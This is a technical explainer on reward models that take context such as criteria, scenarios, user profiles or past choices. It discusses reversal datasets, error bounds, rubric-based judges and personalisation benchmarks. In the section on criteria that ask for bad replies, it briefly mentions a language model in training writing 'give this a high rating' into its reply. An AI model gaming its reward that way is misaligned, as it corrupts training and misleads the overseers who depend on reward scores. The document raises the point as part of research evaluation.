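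Models that can represent cycles are also useful when the context comes from the pair itself, as when each pair makes a different feature stand out. No description of the user or the purpose would explain the resulting cycle, but a General Preference Model could still predict which of two replies people will choose when they see them side by side. However, a developer who trains a language model on these predictions may be teaching it to win side-by-side comparisons, which a user who receives only one reply never makes.

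## Reward models conditioned on context

If the service knows where a summary is going, it can pass that information to the reward model. A context-conditioned reward model takes a description of the context along with the prompt and reply, so it can score summary b higher for a specialist's file than for a phone alert.

The training barely changes. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, write the loss for one query as

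$$-\log\sigma\big(s(x,y^+\mid z)-s(x,y^-\mid z)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ the chosen reply, $y^-$ the rejected one and $z$ the context. This is the Bradley-Terry loss with $z$ added to both scores, so the context matters only if it changes the gap between them.

### What the context input can be

The simplest way to give a reward model context is as text, which requires no changes to the network. Pitis and colleagues put a criterion, a scenario or a user profile before the conversation, and ask for the reply that a reasonable evaluator would score highest "given the following criteria or context".

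Often nobody has written such a description, but the service has a record of the user's past choices. It can put those choices in the input, have a second network compress them into a vector, or adjust some of the reward model's weights for each user. Wang, Zhao and colleagues note that a vector may lose detail, while adjusting the weights usually takes a lot of computation and can overfit to a few choices. Their method, a form of test-time training, adjusts the weights with less computation.

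If numbers can describe both the context and the reply, a simple formula is enough. *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2024) uses a bilinear score:

$$s(x,y\mid z)=z^{\top}\,\Theta\,\phi(x,y)$$

Here $\phi$ lists the features of the reply, $z$ lists the features of the context (in that paper, of the individual), and the matrix $\Theta$ holds the weight of each reply feature for each context feature. If $z$ is always 1, the model becomes an ordinary reward model.

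For the summaries, we can reuse the invented values for brevity, completeness and readability, which were 9, 5 and 1 for a, 1, 9 and 5 for b, and 5, 1 and 9 for c. Nine weights then reproduce all three orders:

| Context | Brevity weight | Completeness weight | Readability weight | Score of a | Score of b | Score of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone alert | 1 | 1 | 0 | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Specialist's file | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 14 | 10 |
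| Patient leaflet | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 6 | 14 |

The features of each summary stay the same, and only their weights change. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) applies a similar idea to robots. When a stove gets hot, the robot's distance from it becomes more important, but the person's preference for safety over efficiency does not change. The method learns that preference separately from the importance of each feature, so what it learns in one context carries over to others. With simulated users, it needed a tenth as many queries as the methods it was compared with. In a separate test, 12 people taught it their own preferences in person. The reduction in queries depends on each feature meaning the same thing in every context, which may not be true of readability, since a doctor and a patient find different texts readable.

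### Why the training data need reversals

A reward model can take context as an input and make almost no use of it. Ignoring a stated criterion barely reduces accuracy if the criterion usually favours the reply that people would have preferred anyway. This is the case with Preference Bench, a test that supplies a written criterion with every query. The reward model that Pitis and colleagues trained chose correctly on 91.3 per cent of the test's queries without the criterion and on 91.9 per cent with it.

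Paired reversals prevent this. The same prompt and the same two replies appear twice, once with a context that favours the first reply and once with a context that favours the second. A model that ignores the context gives the same score difference $d$ both times, so its total loss is

$$-\log\sigma(d)-\log\sigma(-d)$$

This loss is lowest at $d=0$, where it is about 1.39, the same as from giving each preference a probability of one half. The model can lower it further only by giving different scores in the two contexts. With a score difference of 3 in one context and −3 in the other, the loss falls to about 0.10.

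Pitis and colleagues trained on one randomly drawn half of each pair rather than both, which has a similar effect. Since the draw decides which reply wins, a model cannot predict the label from the prompt and replies alone.

They also trained the same base model on 40,000 queries that came with criteria but were not built around reversals. Multifaceted Bench provides a fairer comparison, since neither model had trained on it. Its contexts are system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The base model scored 67.9 per cent, the model trained without reversals scored 64.1, and the model trained with them scored 78.7. The two training sets also differ in other ways, so the reversals may not explain the whole gap between the two trained models.

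### Cycles within a context and across contexts

Once the context is fixed, the model gives each reply a single number, so its preferences within that context cannot form a cycle.

If the service doesn't know the context, it has to average over the possibilities, and the result depends on what it averages. Suppose that in every context the best summary scores 6, the second 3 and the worst 0. Judges who know the context then prefer the best summary to the second about 95 per cent of the time. Averaging the predicted probabilities,

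$$P(a\succ b)=\sum_z p(z)\,\sigma\big(s(a\mid z)-s(b\mid z)\big)$$

gives 62 per cent for a over b, 72 for b over c and 57 for c over a. The cycle is back. Averaging the scores instead gives the same order as the average utilities did, b, a, c, with b ahead of a by 0.15.

The averaged probabilities predict how annotators who picture different uses will vote. If their votes form a cycle, a correct prediction must form one too. The averaged scores show which summary to send when everyone has to get the same one, but they predict the votes poorly, since they imply that only 46 per cent of annotators would prefer a to b.

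Many newer judges compare two replies together instead of scoring each one, and they can produce a cycle even when the context is fixed. A cycle can also arise if whoever writes the context sees the pair first. In one experiment, Pitis and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo both replies before it wrote a criterion. It could have written a criterion favoring brevity for a against b and one favoring completeness for b against c, in which case the context would depend on the pair.

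### Splitting the error in two

Pitis and colleagues derive a bound that separates mistakes about the context from mistakes about the preference within it.

Let $\Delta_z$ be the first reply's utility minus the second's in context $z$. The overall difference is the average over contexts. The model's estimate, marked with hats, has the same form:

$$\Delta=\sum_z p(z\mid x)\,\Delta_z,\qquad \hat\Delta=\sum_z \hat p(z\mid x)\,\hat\Delta_z$$

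To compare them, we add and subtract $\sum_z p(z\mid x)\,\hat\Delta_z$, which combines the true probabilities with the model's differences:

$$\Delta-\hat\Delta=\sum_z p(z\mid x)\big(\Delta_z-\hat\Delta_z\big)+\sum_z\big(p(z\mid x)-\hat p(z\mid x)\big)\hat\Delta_z$$

The size of a sum is never greater than the sum of the sizes of its terms, so

$$\big|\Delta-\hat\Delta\big|\;\le\;\underbrace{\sum_z p(z\mid x)\,\big|\Delta_z-\hat\Delta_z\big|}_{\text{prediction error}}+\underbrace{\sum_z\big|p(z\mid x)-\hat p(z\mid x)\big|\,\big|\hat\Delta_z\big|}_{\text{context inference error}}$$

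Here is an invented case with two contexts:

| | Context 1 | Context 2 | Overall difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.7 | 0.3 | |
| True difference | 2 | −3 | 0.5 |
| Estimated probability | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Estimated difference | 1.8 | −2.6 | −0.4 |

The model prefers the right reply in each context but the wrong one overall. Its error is 0.9. The bound is

$$(0.7\cdot 0.2+0.3\cdot 0.4)+(0.2\cdot 1.8+0.2\cdot 2.6)=0.26+0.88=1.14$$

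The bound is larger than the error because it doesn't account for errors cancelling. If we keep the signs, the prediction errors almost cancel, leaving 0.02, while the inference errors add up to the full 0.88 because the two contexts favour opposite replies. Putting too little weight on context 1 and too much on context 2 both shift the result towards the second reply. If both contexts favoured the first reply, with estimated differences of 1.8 and 2.6, most of the inference error would cancel, leaving 0.16. Mistakes about the context therefore do the most harm when there is a context reversal.

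In this case, better predictions within each context would make the overall estimate slightly worse. If the model predicted the true differences of 2 and −3 but still gave each context a probability of 0.5, its overall estimate would be −0.5. With the right probabilities and its original predictions of 1.8 and −2.6, the overall estimate would be 0.48, which is almost correct.

There is a simpler bound for when a request has one true context $c$ and the model guesses $\hat c$:

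$$\big|\Delta-\hat\Delta\big|\le\big|\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_c\big|+\big|\hat\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_{\hat c}\big|$$

A wrong guess about the context doesn't affect a comparison if both contexts give the same difference in utility. With the earlier utilities of 2, 1 and 0, summary a beats b by one point for both the phone alert and the leaflet, so a model that confuses these uses will still compare a and b correctly, but it will get the comparison between b and c wrong.

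Pitis and colleagues conclude that, if a model judges replies accurately once it has the context, predicting preferences reduces to finding the context. They suggest that annotators might use their time better by describing contexts than by ranking more replies, because a prompt probably has fewer possible contexts than possible replies. This may well be right, but the bound is arithmetic that holds for any numbers, so it can't show that contexts are easier to find than preferences are to predict.

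### The preference reversal datasets of 2024

The two-step approach helps little if reward models can't judge replies correctly even with the context. To test whether they can, Pitis and colleagues built the Reasonable Preference Reversal datasets with GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time.

The researchers started with about 42,000 prompts that had no single correct answer. For each one, GPT-4 Turbo wrote two criteria and two good replies, so that each criterion favoured a different reply. The researchers told it not to use criteria that were direct opposites, such as concise against detailed. It then checked every example against five requirements, which left about 32,000. Next, it wrote a scenario of up to 100 words for each criterion, which had to imply the criterion without stating it. After another check, the researchers dropped any pair in which either half had failed. This left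 10,167 pairs for training and 1,000 for testing.

The researchers then fine-tuned Mistral RM, an existing reward model with 7 billion parameters. They used the reversal data together with 13,333 ordinary queries, to which they attached vague contexts such as "Overall quality". These are the results on the test pairs:

| Model | No context | Criterion | Scenario | User profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
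| Mistral RM | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% | 70.7% |
| Mistral RM after fine-tuning | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 70B | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2% | 90.1% | 74.8% | 73.8% |

Without context, every model is close to chance, as the design requires. Fine-tuning helps most with scenarios. Accuracy is highest with criteria and lowest with profiles. Pitis and colleagues take this ordering as some support for a trade-off, in which more specific contexts make preferences easier to predict but are harder to infer.

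These results show that a small reward model can learn to apply a stated context, but the test was easy. Pitis and colleagues made it easy on purpose, to avoid examples with doubtful labels. GPT-4 Turbo wrote each reply to satisfy one of the criteria, so a model could often succeed by matching the topic of the criterion to the topic of the reply. In the pizza example, one criterion concerns economic impact, and only one essay discusses profits. Even a model with 2 billion parameters reached 96.8 per cent on criteria after fine-tuning.

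The labels are also synthetic. When the researchers judged 100 examples of each kind without seeing the labels, they agreed with the labels on 97 per cent of the criteria examples and 95 per cent of the scenario examples. The fine-tuned model is already at that level, so the test can't show further progress. Pitis and colleagues acknowledge that the data are mostly in English and contain only single-turn conversations, whereas real users often reveal the context over several messages.

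### Inferring a profile from past choices

The profiles in that experiment were synthetic too. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 20 of them, and the researchers chose five whose preferences differed from one another on more than a fifth of the test pairs. GPT-4 Turbo then relabelled the test set as a user with each profile would. To see whether a model could recover a profile, the researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo a few of a user's choices, asked it to describe the user, and passed the description to the fine-tuned reward model.

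| Information about the user | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 52.8% |
| Profile inferred from 2 choices | 63.7% |
| Profile inferred from 8 choices | 69.6% |
| Profile inferred from 32 choices | 76.2% |
| Original profile | 80.3% |

A profile inferred from 32 choices provided 85 per cent of the accuracy gain that the original profile did. The gain varied widely between users. For one who liked creative, story-like replies, accuracy rose from 31.3 to 76.4 per cent, because the model's default preferences were nearly the opposite of the user's. For another, who valued practicality and inclusiveness, it rose only from 53.0 to 60.5 per cent. The set-up made accurate inference easier, since the same model wrote the profiles, made the choices and inferred the profiles from them, with the same instructions for writing and inferring.

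Real users are much harder to predict. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) used choices by 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the replies of two anonymous models, and by 723 participants in PRISM, an international study focused on controversial topics. They kept only pairs on which five AI judges strongly disagreed. Their method uses a language model to guess why a user made each choice. It keeps the explanations that led to correct predictions, tests them on the user's other choices, and condenses them into a description of the user.

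A general language model acted as the judge, using these descriptions and examples of past choices. With Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy rose from 56.7 to 62.0 per cent on Chatbot Arena and from 54.4 to 57.0 per cent on PRISM. Giving the judge the user's demographic details on PRISM did not help; accuracy was 53.9 per cent. But Ryan and colleagues also fine-tuned an ordinary reward model on each dataset, with no information about the individual. It did better than any of these judges, and adding the descriptions to it made no clear difference.

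They also tested methods that turn past choices into a learned vector. With an 8-billion-parameter model, variational preference learning, which infers a vector for each user, scored 54.9 per cent on Chatbot Arena, and PAL, which represents each user as a mixture of a few typical ones, scored 56.7. The ordinary reward model scored 68.3, though it had the advantage of training on the unfiltered datasets.

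One explanation is a lack of data. The median Chatbot Arena user had made only seven choices, and accuracy rose by about 0.8 points with each additional choice. Users' inconsistency also limits any model's accuracy. In the small study described earlier, participants repeated their choice after three days in 68 per cent of cases. If every pair were equally uncertain, each person would have an 80 per cent chance of picking their usual favourite, since $0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$. Even a perfect model could then predict no more than 80 per cent of their choices.

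The descriptions contain some truth about the users. PRISM participants had written a sentence or two on what they wanted from a language model. Another model judged that the descriptions from the 70B model matched the user's own statement in 56 per cent of cases and a random user's statement in about 47 per cent, a small but real difference.

Later work also finds that profiles help unevenly. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that whether a user profile improves a reward model depends on the language model it is built on. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), an evaluator compared replies written with and without a user's profile. It preferred the replies written without the profile in 62.5 per cent of comparisons, but this fell to 54.8 per cent when the evaluator was also given the profile. With a scrambled profile, the drop was 57 per cent smaller. The remaining drop did not depend on the profile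 matching the user.

With so few choices per user, a model should also report its uncertainty. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a model that takes in example choices with a shared but unstated criterion. It outputs a Beta distribution over the probability, from 0 to 1, that one reply is better, rather than a single value. A narrow distribution around 0.5 would mean that people who apply this criterion are evenly split, while a wide one would mean that the examples don't settle which reply is better. An ordinary reward model gives both replies the same score in either case.

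### Models that follow written principles

Other successors keep the context as text and are designed to follow instructions that did not appear in training. For *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) wrote 200 principles, such as "Favor responses using clear, concise language", and used 150 for training and 50 for testing. Their 8-billion-parameter model receives a principle, a prompt and several replies, writes out its reasoning, then scores and ranks the replies.

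For the test, ten language models wrote replies that tried to follow each principle. Four leading models ranked the replies, and an algorithm found the order that most of the four agreed on. Two people then checked every ranking, and only those both approved were kept. The reward model agreed with 81.9 per cent of the resulting pairwise preferences. GPT-4.1 agreed with 82.5 per cent, but it had helped to produce the labels, which probably raised its figure.

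When Yu and colleagues trained and tested their model without the principles, its accuracy fell from 81.9 to 67.4 per cent. More than half of its advantage over chance therefore did not depend on knowing the principle, probably because some replies were better by most standards. The training method made a larger difference than the principles did. The model reached 81.9 per cent with reinforcement learning, in which it earned a reward for accurate rankings, but only 62.3 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. Yu and colleagues suggest that ordinary fine-tuning led the model to memorise its examples.

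The principles can also come from human judgements. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses comments that annotators wrote about replies for NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 project. A language model extracted about 1.2 million principles, such as "clarity", from these comments and recorded, yes or no, whether the reply satisfied each one. The researchers kept a principle only if all three annotators had mentioned something similar, which left about 100,000. Like the filtering of labels described earlier, this can discard the view of an annotator who had a different use in mind.

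Their reward model takes a prompt, one reply and a principle, and learns to answer yes or no. The score is

$$s(x,y\mid z)=\log P(\text{yes}\mid x,y,z)-\log P(\text{no}\mid x,y,z)$$

The training data contain no comparisons, so opposite preferences cannot contradict one another. Summary a can satisfy "brevity" and fail "completeness", and both labels are true. Someone still has to decide which principle applies. On JudgeBench, a test of mostly factual and logical correctness, the model scored 76.3 per cent when the researchers chose a suitable principle for each part of the test by hand, and 70.9 per cent when they used "accuracy of information" for every query.

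A criterion attached to a preference need not be the reason for it. When the criterion is clarity, for example, an annotator might pick the clearer summary because it is also more accurate. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (2026) proposes checking for this by having two judges score the same replies, one with the criterion and one without. If both would put the replies in the same order for the same reasons, the criterion explains little and the pair is poor training data. The method separately tests whether the criterion matters at all across the replies to a prompt and whether it explains which reply won in each pair.

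### Models that write their own rubrics

When nobody supplies a principle, a model can write one. In *OpenRubrics* (2025), one model reads the prompt and writes a rubric, a list of criteria for judging replies to that prompt. A second model then uses the rubric to choose between two replies. These two steps closely resemble the two parts of a context function, except that the first model outputs a single context instead of a probability for each possible context.

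*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains both models to make the final choice match the preference labels. This training rewards rubrics that lead to the recorded choice, whether or not they describe what the annotator had in mind.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) reports that training worked better with a separate rubric for each prompt than with a fixed list of general criteria, because the general criteria missed what particular prompts required. Rubrics were also more accurate when they were written with a reference answer.

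However, a rubric written from the prompt cannot recover context that the prompt doesn't contain, such as where a summary will be used. When the choice is between a and b, at most 65 per cent of its judgements will agree with the annotators, the same as for an ordinary reward model. But the rubric makes its assumption visible, whereas an ordinary reward model's assumptions are hidden in its weights. A specialist who sees that the rubric rewards brevity could replace it.

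A judge may also be given bad rubrics. *C2* (2026) trains a reward model on examples that each include one helpful and one misleading rubric. The 8-billion-parameter model did as well as a similar model given rubrics from a model four times larger. But calling a rubric misleading assumes that each pair has one correct label. In the reversal datasets, a different criterion makes the opposite label correct. A model trained to discount any rubric that contradicts the recorded choice could therefore learn to reject the specialist's rubric as misleading.

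### Tests with human labels

The gain from context is much smaller when people, not language models, provide the labels:

| Test | Source of the labels | Source of the context | Accuracy without context | Accuracy with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference reversals, scenarios (Pitis and colleagues) | GPT-4 Turbo | Written with the data | 51.1% | 96.2% |
| Principles (Yu and colleagues) | Four models, checked by people | Written with the data | 67.4% | 81.9% |
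| PrincipleBench (Wang, Zeng and colleagues) | Three annotators, unanimous | Question put to the annotators | 89.5% | 91.6% |
| Chatbot Arena (Pitis and colleagues) | Users | Guessed by GPT-4 Turbo | 77.2% | 78.1% |
| Chatbot Arena, contested pairs (Ryan and colleagues) | Users | Inferred from past choices | 71.5% | 72.2% |
| PRISM, contested pairs (Ryan and colleagues) | Participants | Inferred from past choices | 63.5% | 64.0% |

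Sampling error could explain the small differences in the last four rows. For example, PrincipleBench has 487 pairs, so a difference of 2.1 points is about ten pairs.

Pitis and colleagues also report an accuracy of 90.9 per cent on Chatbot Arena, but for that figure GPT-4 Turbo wrote the context after seeing which reply the user had chosen, so the context could reveal the choice. The increase of less than one point is a fairer measure of what a model can guess about the context from the prompt and the two replies.

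PrincipleBench is the most direct test of written principles with human labels, and some of its conversations have up to ten earlier turns. In each pair, one reply satisfies a principle, such as avoiding repetition, and the other does not. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model got 89.5 per cent of the pairs right without the principle as input. The reply that satisfied the principle must usually have been better overall, so adding the principle could improve accuracy only a little.

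Models that reason in writing did worse on PrincipleBench. The version Wang, Zeng and colleagues trained to reason scored 83.8 per cent, and the model from *RewardAnything* scored 73.5 per cent. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that reasoning models, which mostly learn from problems with correct answers, give too much weight to correctness when the principle specifies a different criterion. Part of the *RewardAnything* model's deficit comes from stricter marking, because models that compare replies side by side had to choose correctly with the replies in both orders.

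The human tests therefore don't show that context is useless. In PrincipleBench the context was known but rarely changed the answer. In the other three tests, context may have mattered, but a model had to infer it. None of the tests in the table combines human labels with a recorded context that reverses the preference. The annotations behind PrincipleBench might make such a test possible, since annotators marked several kinds of fault in each reply. Researchers could select pairs in which one reply avoids repetition but omits key information, while the other is complete but repetitive. An ordinary reward model would then have to fail on one of the two principles.

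## Whether models use the context they are given

Suppose the service adds the words "for a specialist's file" to its request. The specialist gets a summary like b only if three conditions hold. First, the added words must affect the model's output. Second, they must change its preference from a to b. Third, the language model that writes the summary must follow the changed preference.

High accuracy on the reversal datasets does not separate these abilities, because a model can often succeed there by matching topics.

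### Criteria that ask for bad replies

Pitis and colleagues also tested two criteria that a model could not satisfy by matching topics, adding them to queries from Chatbot Arena and Preference Bench. Under the nonsense criterion, the response should make no sense and the rating should be random, so a model that follows it should agree with the original labels half the time. Under the inverted criterion, the response should be a bad example and the model should "give poor responses higher ratings". A model that normally agrees with 78 per cent of the labels should then agree with 22 per cent.

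These are the results on Chatbot Arena:

| Model | No criterion | Nonsense criterion | Inverted criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM, 13B | 77.1% | 71.8% | 71.9% |
| Mistral RM, 7B | 77.6% | 66.7% | 64.8% |
| Mistral RM after fine-tuning on reversals | 77.2% | 53.5% | 51.8% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 70B | 77.8% | 45.2% | 35.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.0% | 49.8% | 39.3% |

UltraRM, an ordinary reward model, kept most of its usual preferences even when the criterion asked for the opposite. Mistral RM's preferences changed more, but a move towards 50 per cent is weak evidence that a model applied the criterion, because any strange text in the input could make its scores noisier. Only a result well below 50 per cent shows that the inverted criterion reversed the model's preferences. Of the nine models tested, only Llama 3 Instruct 70B and GPT-4 Turbo fell below 50 per cent on both datasets.

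Fine-tuning on reversals helped more on Preference Bench than on Chatbot Arena. With the inverted criterion, where lower agreement with the labels is better, fine-tuning reduced the model's agreement on Preference Bench from 50.5 to 29.3 per cent. On Chatbot Arena, the fine-tuned model only reached chance.

The nonsense criterion is harder to interpret. Llama 3 Instruct 70B agreed with 28.9 per cent of the labels on Preference Bench. This suggests that it followed the first half of the instruction and rewarded the reply that made less sense, so its mistake did not come from ignoring the context.

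The instruction came in the part of the input meant for criteria, where a context-conditioned reward model ought to follow it. One could argue that a reward model should resist such an instruction when it appears in a reply, since a language model in training might learn to write "give this a high rating" there. All nine models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones have superseded them, so the scores don't show what current models do.

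### Swapping the labels in a user's history

When the context is a user's past choices rather than an explicit criterion, a model has to infer what to reward from the labels that mark one reply as chosen and the other as rejected. If a user has repeatedly chosen the thorough summary over the short one, swapping the labels describes a user with the opposite taste, even though the text of the replies is the same.

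Wang, Zhao and colleagues used this fact to test personalised reward models. They trained two very small language models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, to score replies given four of a user's earlier choices. They then swapped some of the labels in that history and checked whether the prediction changed. They included only queries that the model had first answered correctly, and only swaps after which every user consistent with the altered history would prefer the other reply. A model that used the history correctly would therefore change its answer every time, but on average the models did so in 14.05 per cent of cases.

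On a dataset called UF-P-2, adding the user's history raised Qwen's accuracy on the training data from 48.44 to 97.06 per cent, and Llama's from 49.55 to 99.81 per cent, so the models were not simply ignoring it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues suggest that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions the user had asked before, rather than on which replies the user had chosen.

The training data could make such a shortcut possible. Each of the 7,516 examples includes four past choices drawn from a pool of 100, which gives almost four million possible combinations. The questions in the history therefore nearly always identify the example, so a model could memorise the right answer for each one without learning anything about the user.

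Accuracy on new queries supports this explanation. With the history, Qwen scored only 53.33 per cent on the UF-P-2 test set, and Llama 51.88. If a model used the labels correctly on a share $f$ of the queries and guessed on the rest, its accuracy would be

$$f+\frac{1-f}{2}=\frac{1+f}{2}$$

An accuracy of 53.33 per cent corresponds to an $f$ of about 7 per cent, so the low rate of changed predictions and the low test accuracy are largely the same finding.

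Explaining the labels in the prompt did not reliably help. The researchers trained and tested Qwen with an added paragraph explaining what "chosen" and "rejected" meant and how to compare the two. On UF-P-2, the share of changed predictions rose from 6.83 to 8.98 per cent. On UF-P-4, a similar dataset with four kinds of user, it fell from 20.82 to 8.17 per cent, and accuracy also fell.

### Writing past choices into the weights

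Their remedy, preference-aligned test-time training, takes the history out of the prompt and uses it to adjust a few of the model's weights. For each past choice, the model reads both replies and produces a list of numbers for each, $k^+$ for the chosen reply and $k^-$ for the rejected one. It then updates a weight matrix $W$:

$$W \leftarrow W+\eta\,v\,(k^+-k^-)^{\top}$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and the vector $v$ comes from the part of the model that turns its internal numbers into a score. In the simplified version that the researchers analyse, with one layer, the updates change the score of a new reply with numbers $k$ by

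$$c\sum_i (k_i^+-k_i^-)\cdot k$$

where $c$ is a constant, which we take to be positive. New replies that resemble the user's past choices gain, and those that resemble the rejected replies lose.

Suppose the numbers are the invented values for brevity, completeness and readability used earlier, and the user once chose summary a over b. Then $k^+-k^-$ is $(9,5,1)-(1,9,5)=(8,-4,-4)$. For another study, a short summary has the values $(8,4,3)$ and a thorough one $(2,8,5)$. If $c$ is 0.01, the short summary gains 0.36 and the thorough one loses 0.36, so the comparison moves by 0.72 towards the short one. If the labels are swapped, so that b was chosen over a, it moves by 0.72 towards the thorough one.

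Swapping every label always reverses the adjustment exactly. The prediction changes only if the adjustment is larger than the preference that the model had before it saw the history. In the experiments, predictions changed in 77.81 per cent of cases on average. Since the formula guarantees that the labels set the direction of the adjustment, accuracy on new queries is better evidence that the method works. These are the figures for Qwen:

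| Dataset | No history | History in the prompt | Best existing method | Preference-aligned test-time training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UF-P-2 | 49.9% | 53.3% | 69.6% | 75.4% |
| UF-P-4 | 58.4% | 60.5% | 60.5% | 64.0% |
| PersonalLLM | 48.8% | 51.1% | 58.2% | 61.3% |

The largest gain over the best existing method, Meta Reward Modeling, is 5.85 points, on UF-P-2. Meta Reward Modeling also adjusts a few parameters for each user, and on this dataset both methods did far better than putting the history in the prompt.

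But the result may not carry over to larger models, which might use the labels in a prompt much more reliably than models with 0.5 or 1 billion parameters. The users are also artificial, and they choose much more consistently than real people do. A "user" in UF-P-2 is a rule that always picks the reply rated higher for helpfulness, or always the one rated higher for honesty. PersonalLLM simulates users by mixing the scores of ten reward models.

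### The same preference in two situations

Current assistants often keep a list of what they have learned about a user, such as "prefers short answers". An entry like this leaves out the preference's context, so the assistant has to decide when it applies. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests whether assistants can do this. Its pairs have the same structure as those in the reversal datasets, though the benchmark does not test reward models.

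Each of its 1,227 pairs keeps the stored preference and the request the same and changes only the situation. In one pair, the user wants food so hot that it numbs the mouth, and asks, "What should I order?" In the first situation, the user is eating alone. In the second, the user will share the bowl with somebody who has been hiccuping since trying the table sauce. The user still has the preference then, but it should not decide the order.

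GPT-5.5 wrote the pairs, which cover 45 preferences and eight kinds of situation, including companions, limited time and limited money. The assistant sees the relevant preference in a list with 15 others, then the situation, then in most cases unrelated conversation, and finally the request. Its instructions are to use the stored preferences when they are relevant.

In the selection test, the assistant chooses from the same four replies in both situations. One follows the preference, one departs from it and says so, one departs from it without comment, and one answers a different question. To succeed on a pair, the assistant must choose the first reply where the preference applies and either the second or third where it does not. In the writing test, the assistant writes its own reply to each situation.

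| Model | Selecting: follows the preference when it applies | Selecting: follows it when it does not | Selecting: right in both situations | Writing: follows it in both situations | Writing: right in both situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.4% | 11.5% | 66.4% | 88.7% | 9.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 76.0% | 18.3% | 59.5% | 83.6% | 10.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 75.1% | 18.4% | 58.4% | 90.8% | 5.7% |
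| GPT-6 Astra | 71.2% | 14.7% | 57.9% | 71.0% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.9% | 22.9% | 57.9% | 75.1% | 18.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 76.4% | 23.0% | 55.2% | 81.3% | 13.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 71.6% | 20.3% | 54.1% | 81.2% | 12.7% |
| Grok 4.6 | 75.1% | 57.4% | 23.6% | 92.0% | 3.6% |

When selecting, every model except Grok 4.6 followed the preference more often where it applied than where it did not, by over 50 percentage points. When Lu and colleagues removed the situation, the gap fell to nearly zero, and the models followed the preference more than 80 per cent of the time.

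For each of the five models tested, more than half of the gap remains without the stored preference. The models still chose the matching reply in 30 to 40 per cent of the situations where the preference applied, and in only 2 to 3 per cent of the others. Whatever the user's tastes, ordering extra chillies looks more sensible for someone eating alone than for someone sharing with a person who has the hiccups.

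### How clear the pairs are to people

Some of the failures may come from the pairs themselves. Two annotators judged whether the preference applied in each situation of 200 sampled pairs, and agreed 99.25 per cent of the time. However, the researchers had rewritten situations in 107 of these pairs before the annotators judged them, while the models answered the original versions. Both annotators confirmed the intended direction in 180 pairs, including all 93 that had not been rewritten. They found the opposite direction in 16 of the rewritten pairs.

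The annotators were less satisfied with the candidate replies. Both annotators accepted the reply that follows the preference in 78.5 per cent of the situations meant to call for it, and rejected it in 82.5 per cent of those meant to rule it out. If these judgements are independent, about 65 per cent of pairs meet both conditions. Claude Opus 5 had the best selection score, 66.4 per cent, which may already be near the maximum the pairs allow.

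### From choosing a reply to writing one

The results for writing are much worse, and they are about as bad for pairs where the model selected correctly. Claude Opus 5 selected correctly in both situations for 719 of the pairs that Lu and colleagues could compare across the two tests. In 641 of these (89.2 per cent), it still followed the preference in both of its own replies, compared with 88.7 per cent for all pairs.

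One pair concerns a user who drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee and asks what to order at a market. The user's wristband has enough credit for anything on offer in the first situation, but only enough for the self-serve urn in the second. When choosing among the candidates, Claude Opus 5 picked the pour-over in the first situation and the house drip coffee in the second. When writing its own reply to the second, it began "Skip the urn", suggested spending the credit on food, and told the user to walk to another café. This reply reflected the shortage of credit but still aimed to satisfy the preference.

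The scoring counts the advice as a failure because the user asked what to order there, though someone that particular about coffee might be happy with it.

A written reply also fails if it relies, even implicitly, on the preference where it should not. The researchers excluded pairs in which a reply hedged, for example by recommending one dish for eating alone and another for eating with company. This left between 1,011 and 1,153 pairs for each model.

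Another language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, judged the written replies, and nobody checked its verdicts against human ones. There is some evidence that it did not simply find the preference in every reply. It scored reliance on the preference from 0 to 100. In situations where the preference did not apply, the average scores for the six models tested were between 65 and 84 when the models had access to the stored preferences, and between 8 and 16 when they did not. False alarms of 8 to 16 points could lower the success rates somewhat, but they cannot explain most of the failures.

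The success rates for selecting and writing are still not directly comparable, because a written reply has to meet more conditions. Lu and colleagues also suggest that the candidate replies make selection easier by showing the assistant how a reply could set the preference aside. They propose having the assistant draft one reply that follows the preference and one that does not, then choose between them.

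### Stricter instructions

Lu and colleagues tested a prompt explaining that a preference can be true without applying to the current request. In the selection test, it made Claude Opus 5 less likely to follow the preference overall, but no better at telling when the preference applied. The model followed the preference in 3.6 per cent of cases where it did not apply, down from 11.5, and in 67.6 per cent of cases where it did, down from 76.4. The gap between the two rates barely changed, from 64.9 points to 64.0.

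Five models completed the writing test with the stricter prompt:

| Model | Selecting: gap between situations, usual prompt | Same, stricter prompt | Writing: right in both, usual prompt | Same, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.6 points | 58.1 points | 17.9% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 56.0 points | 61.3 points | 18.3% | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.5 points | 57.2 points | 13.5% | 11.9% |
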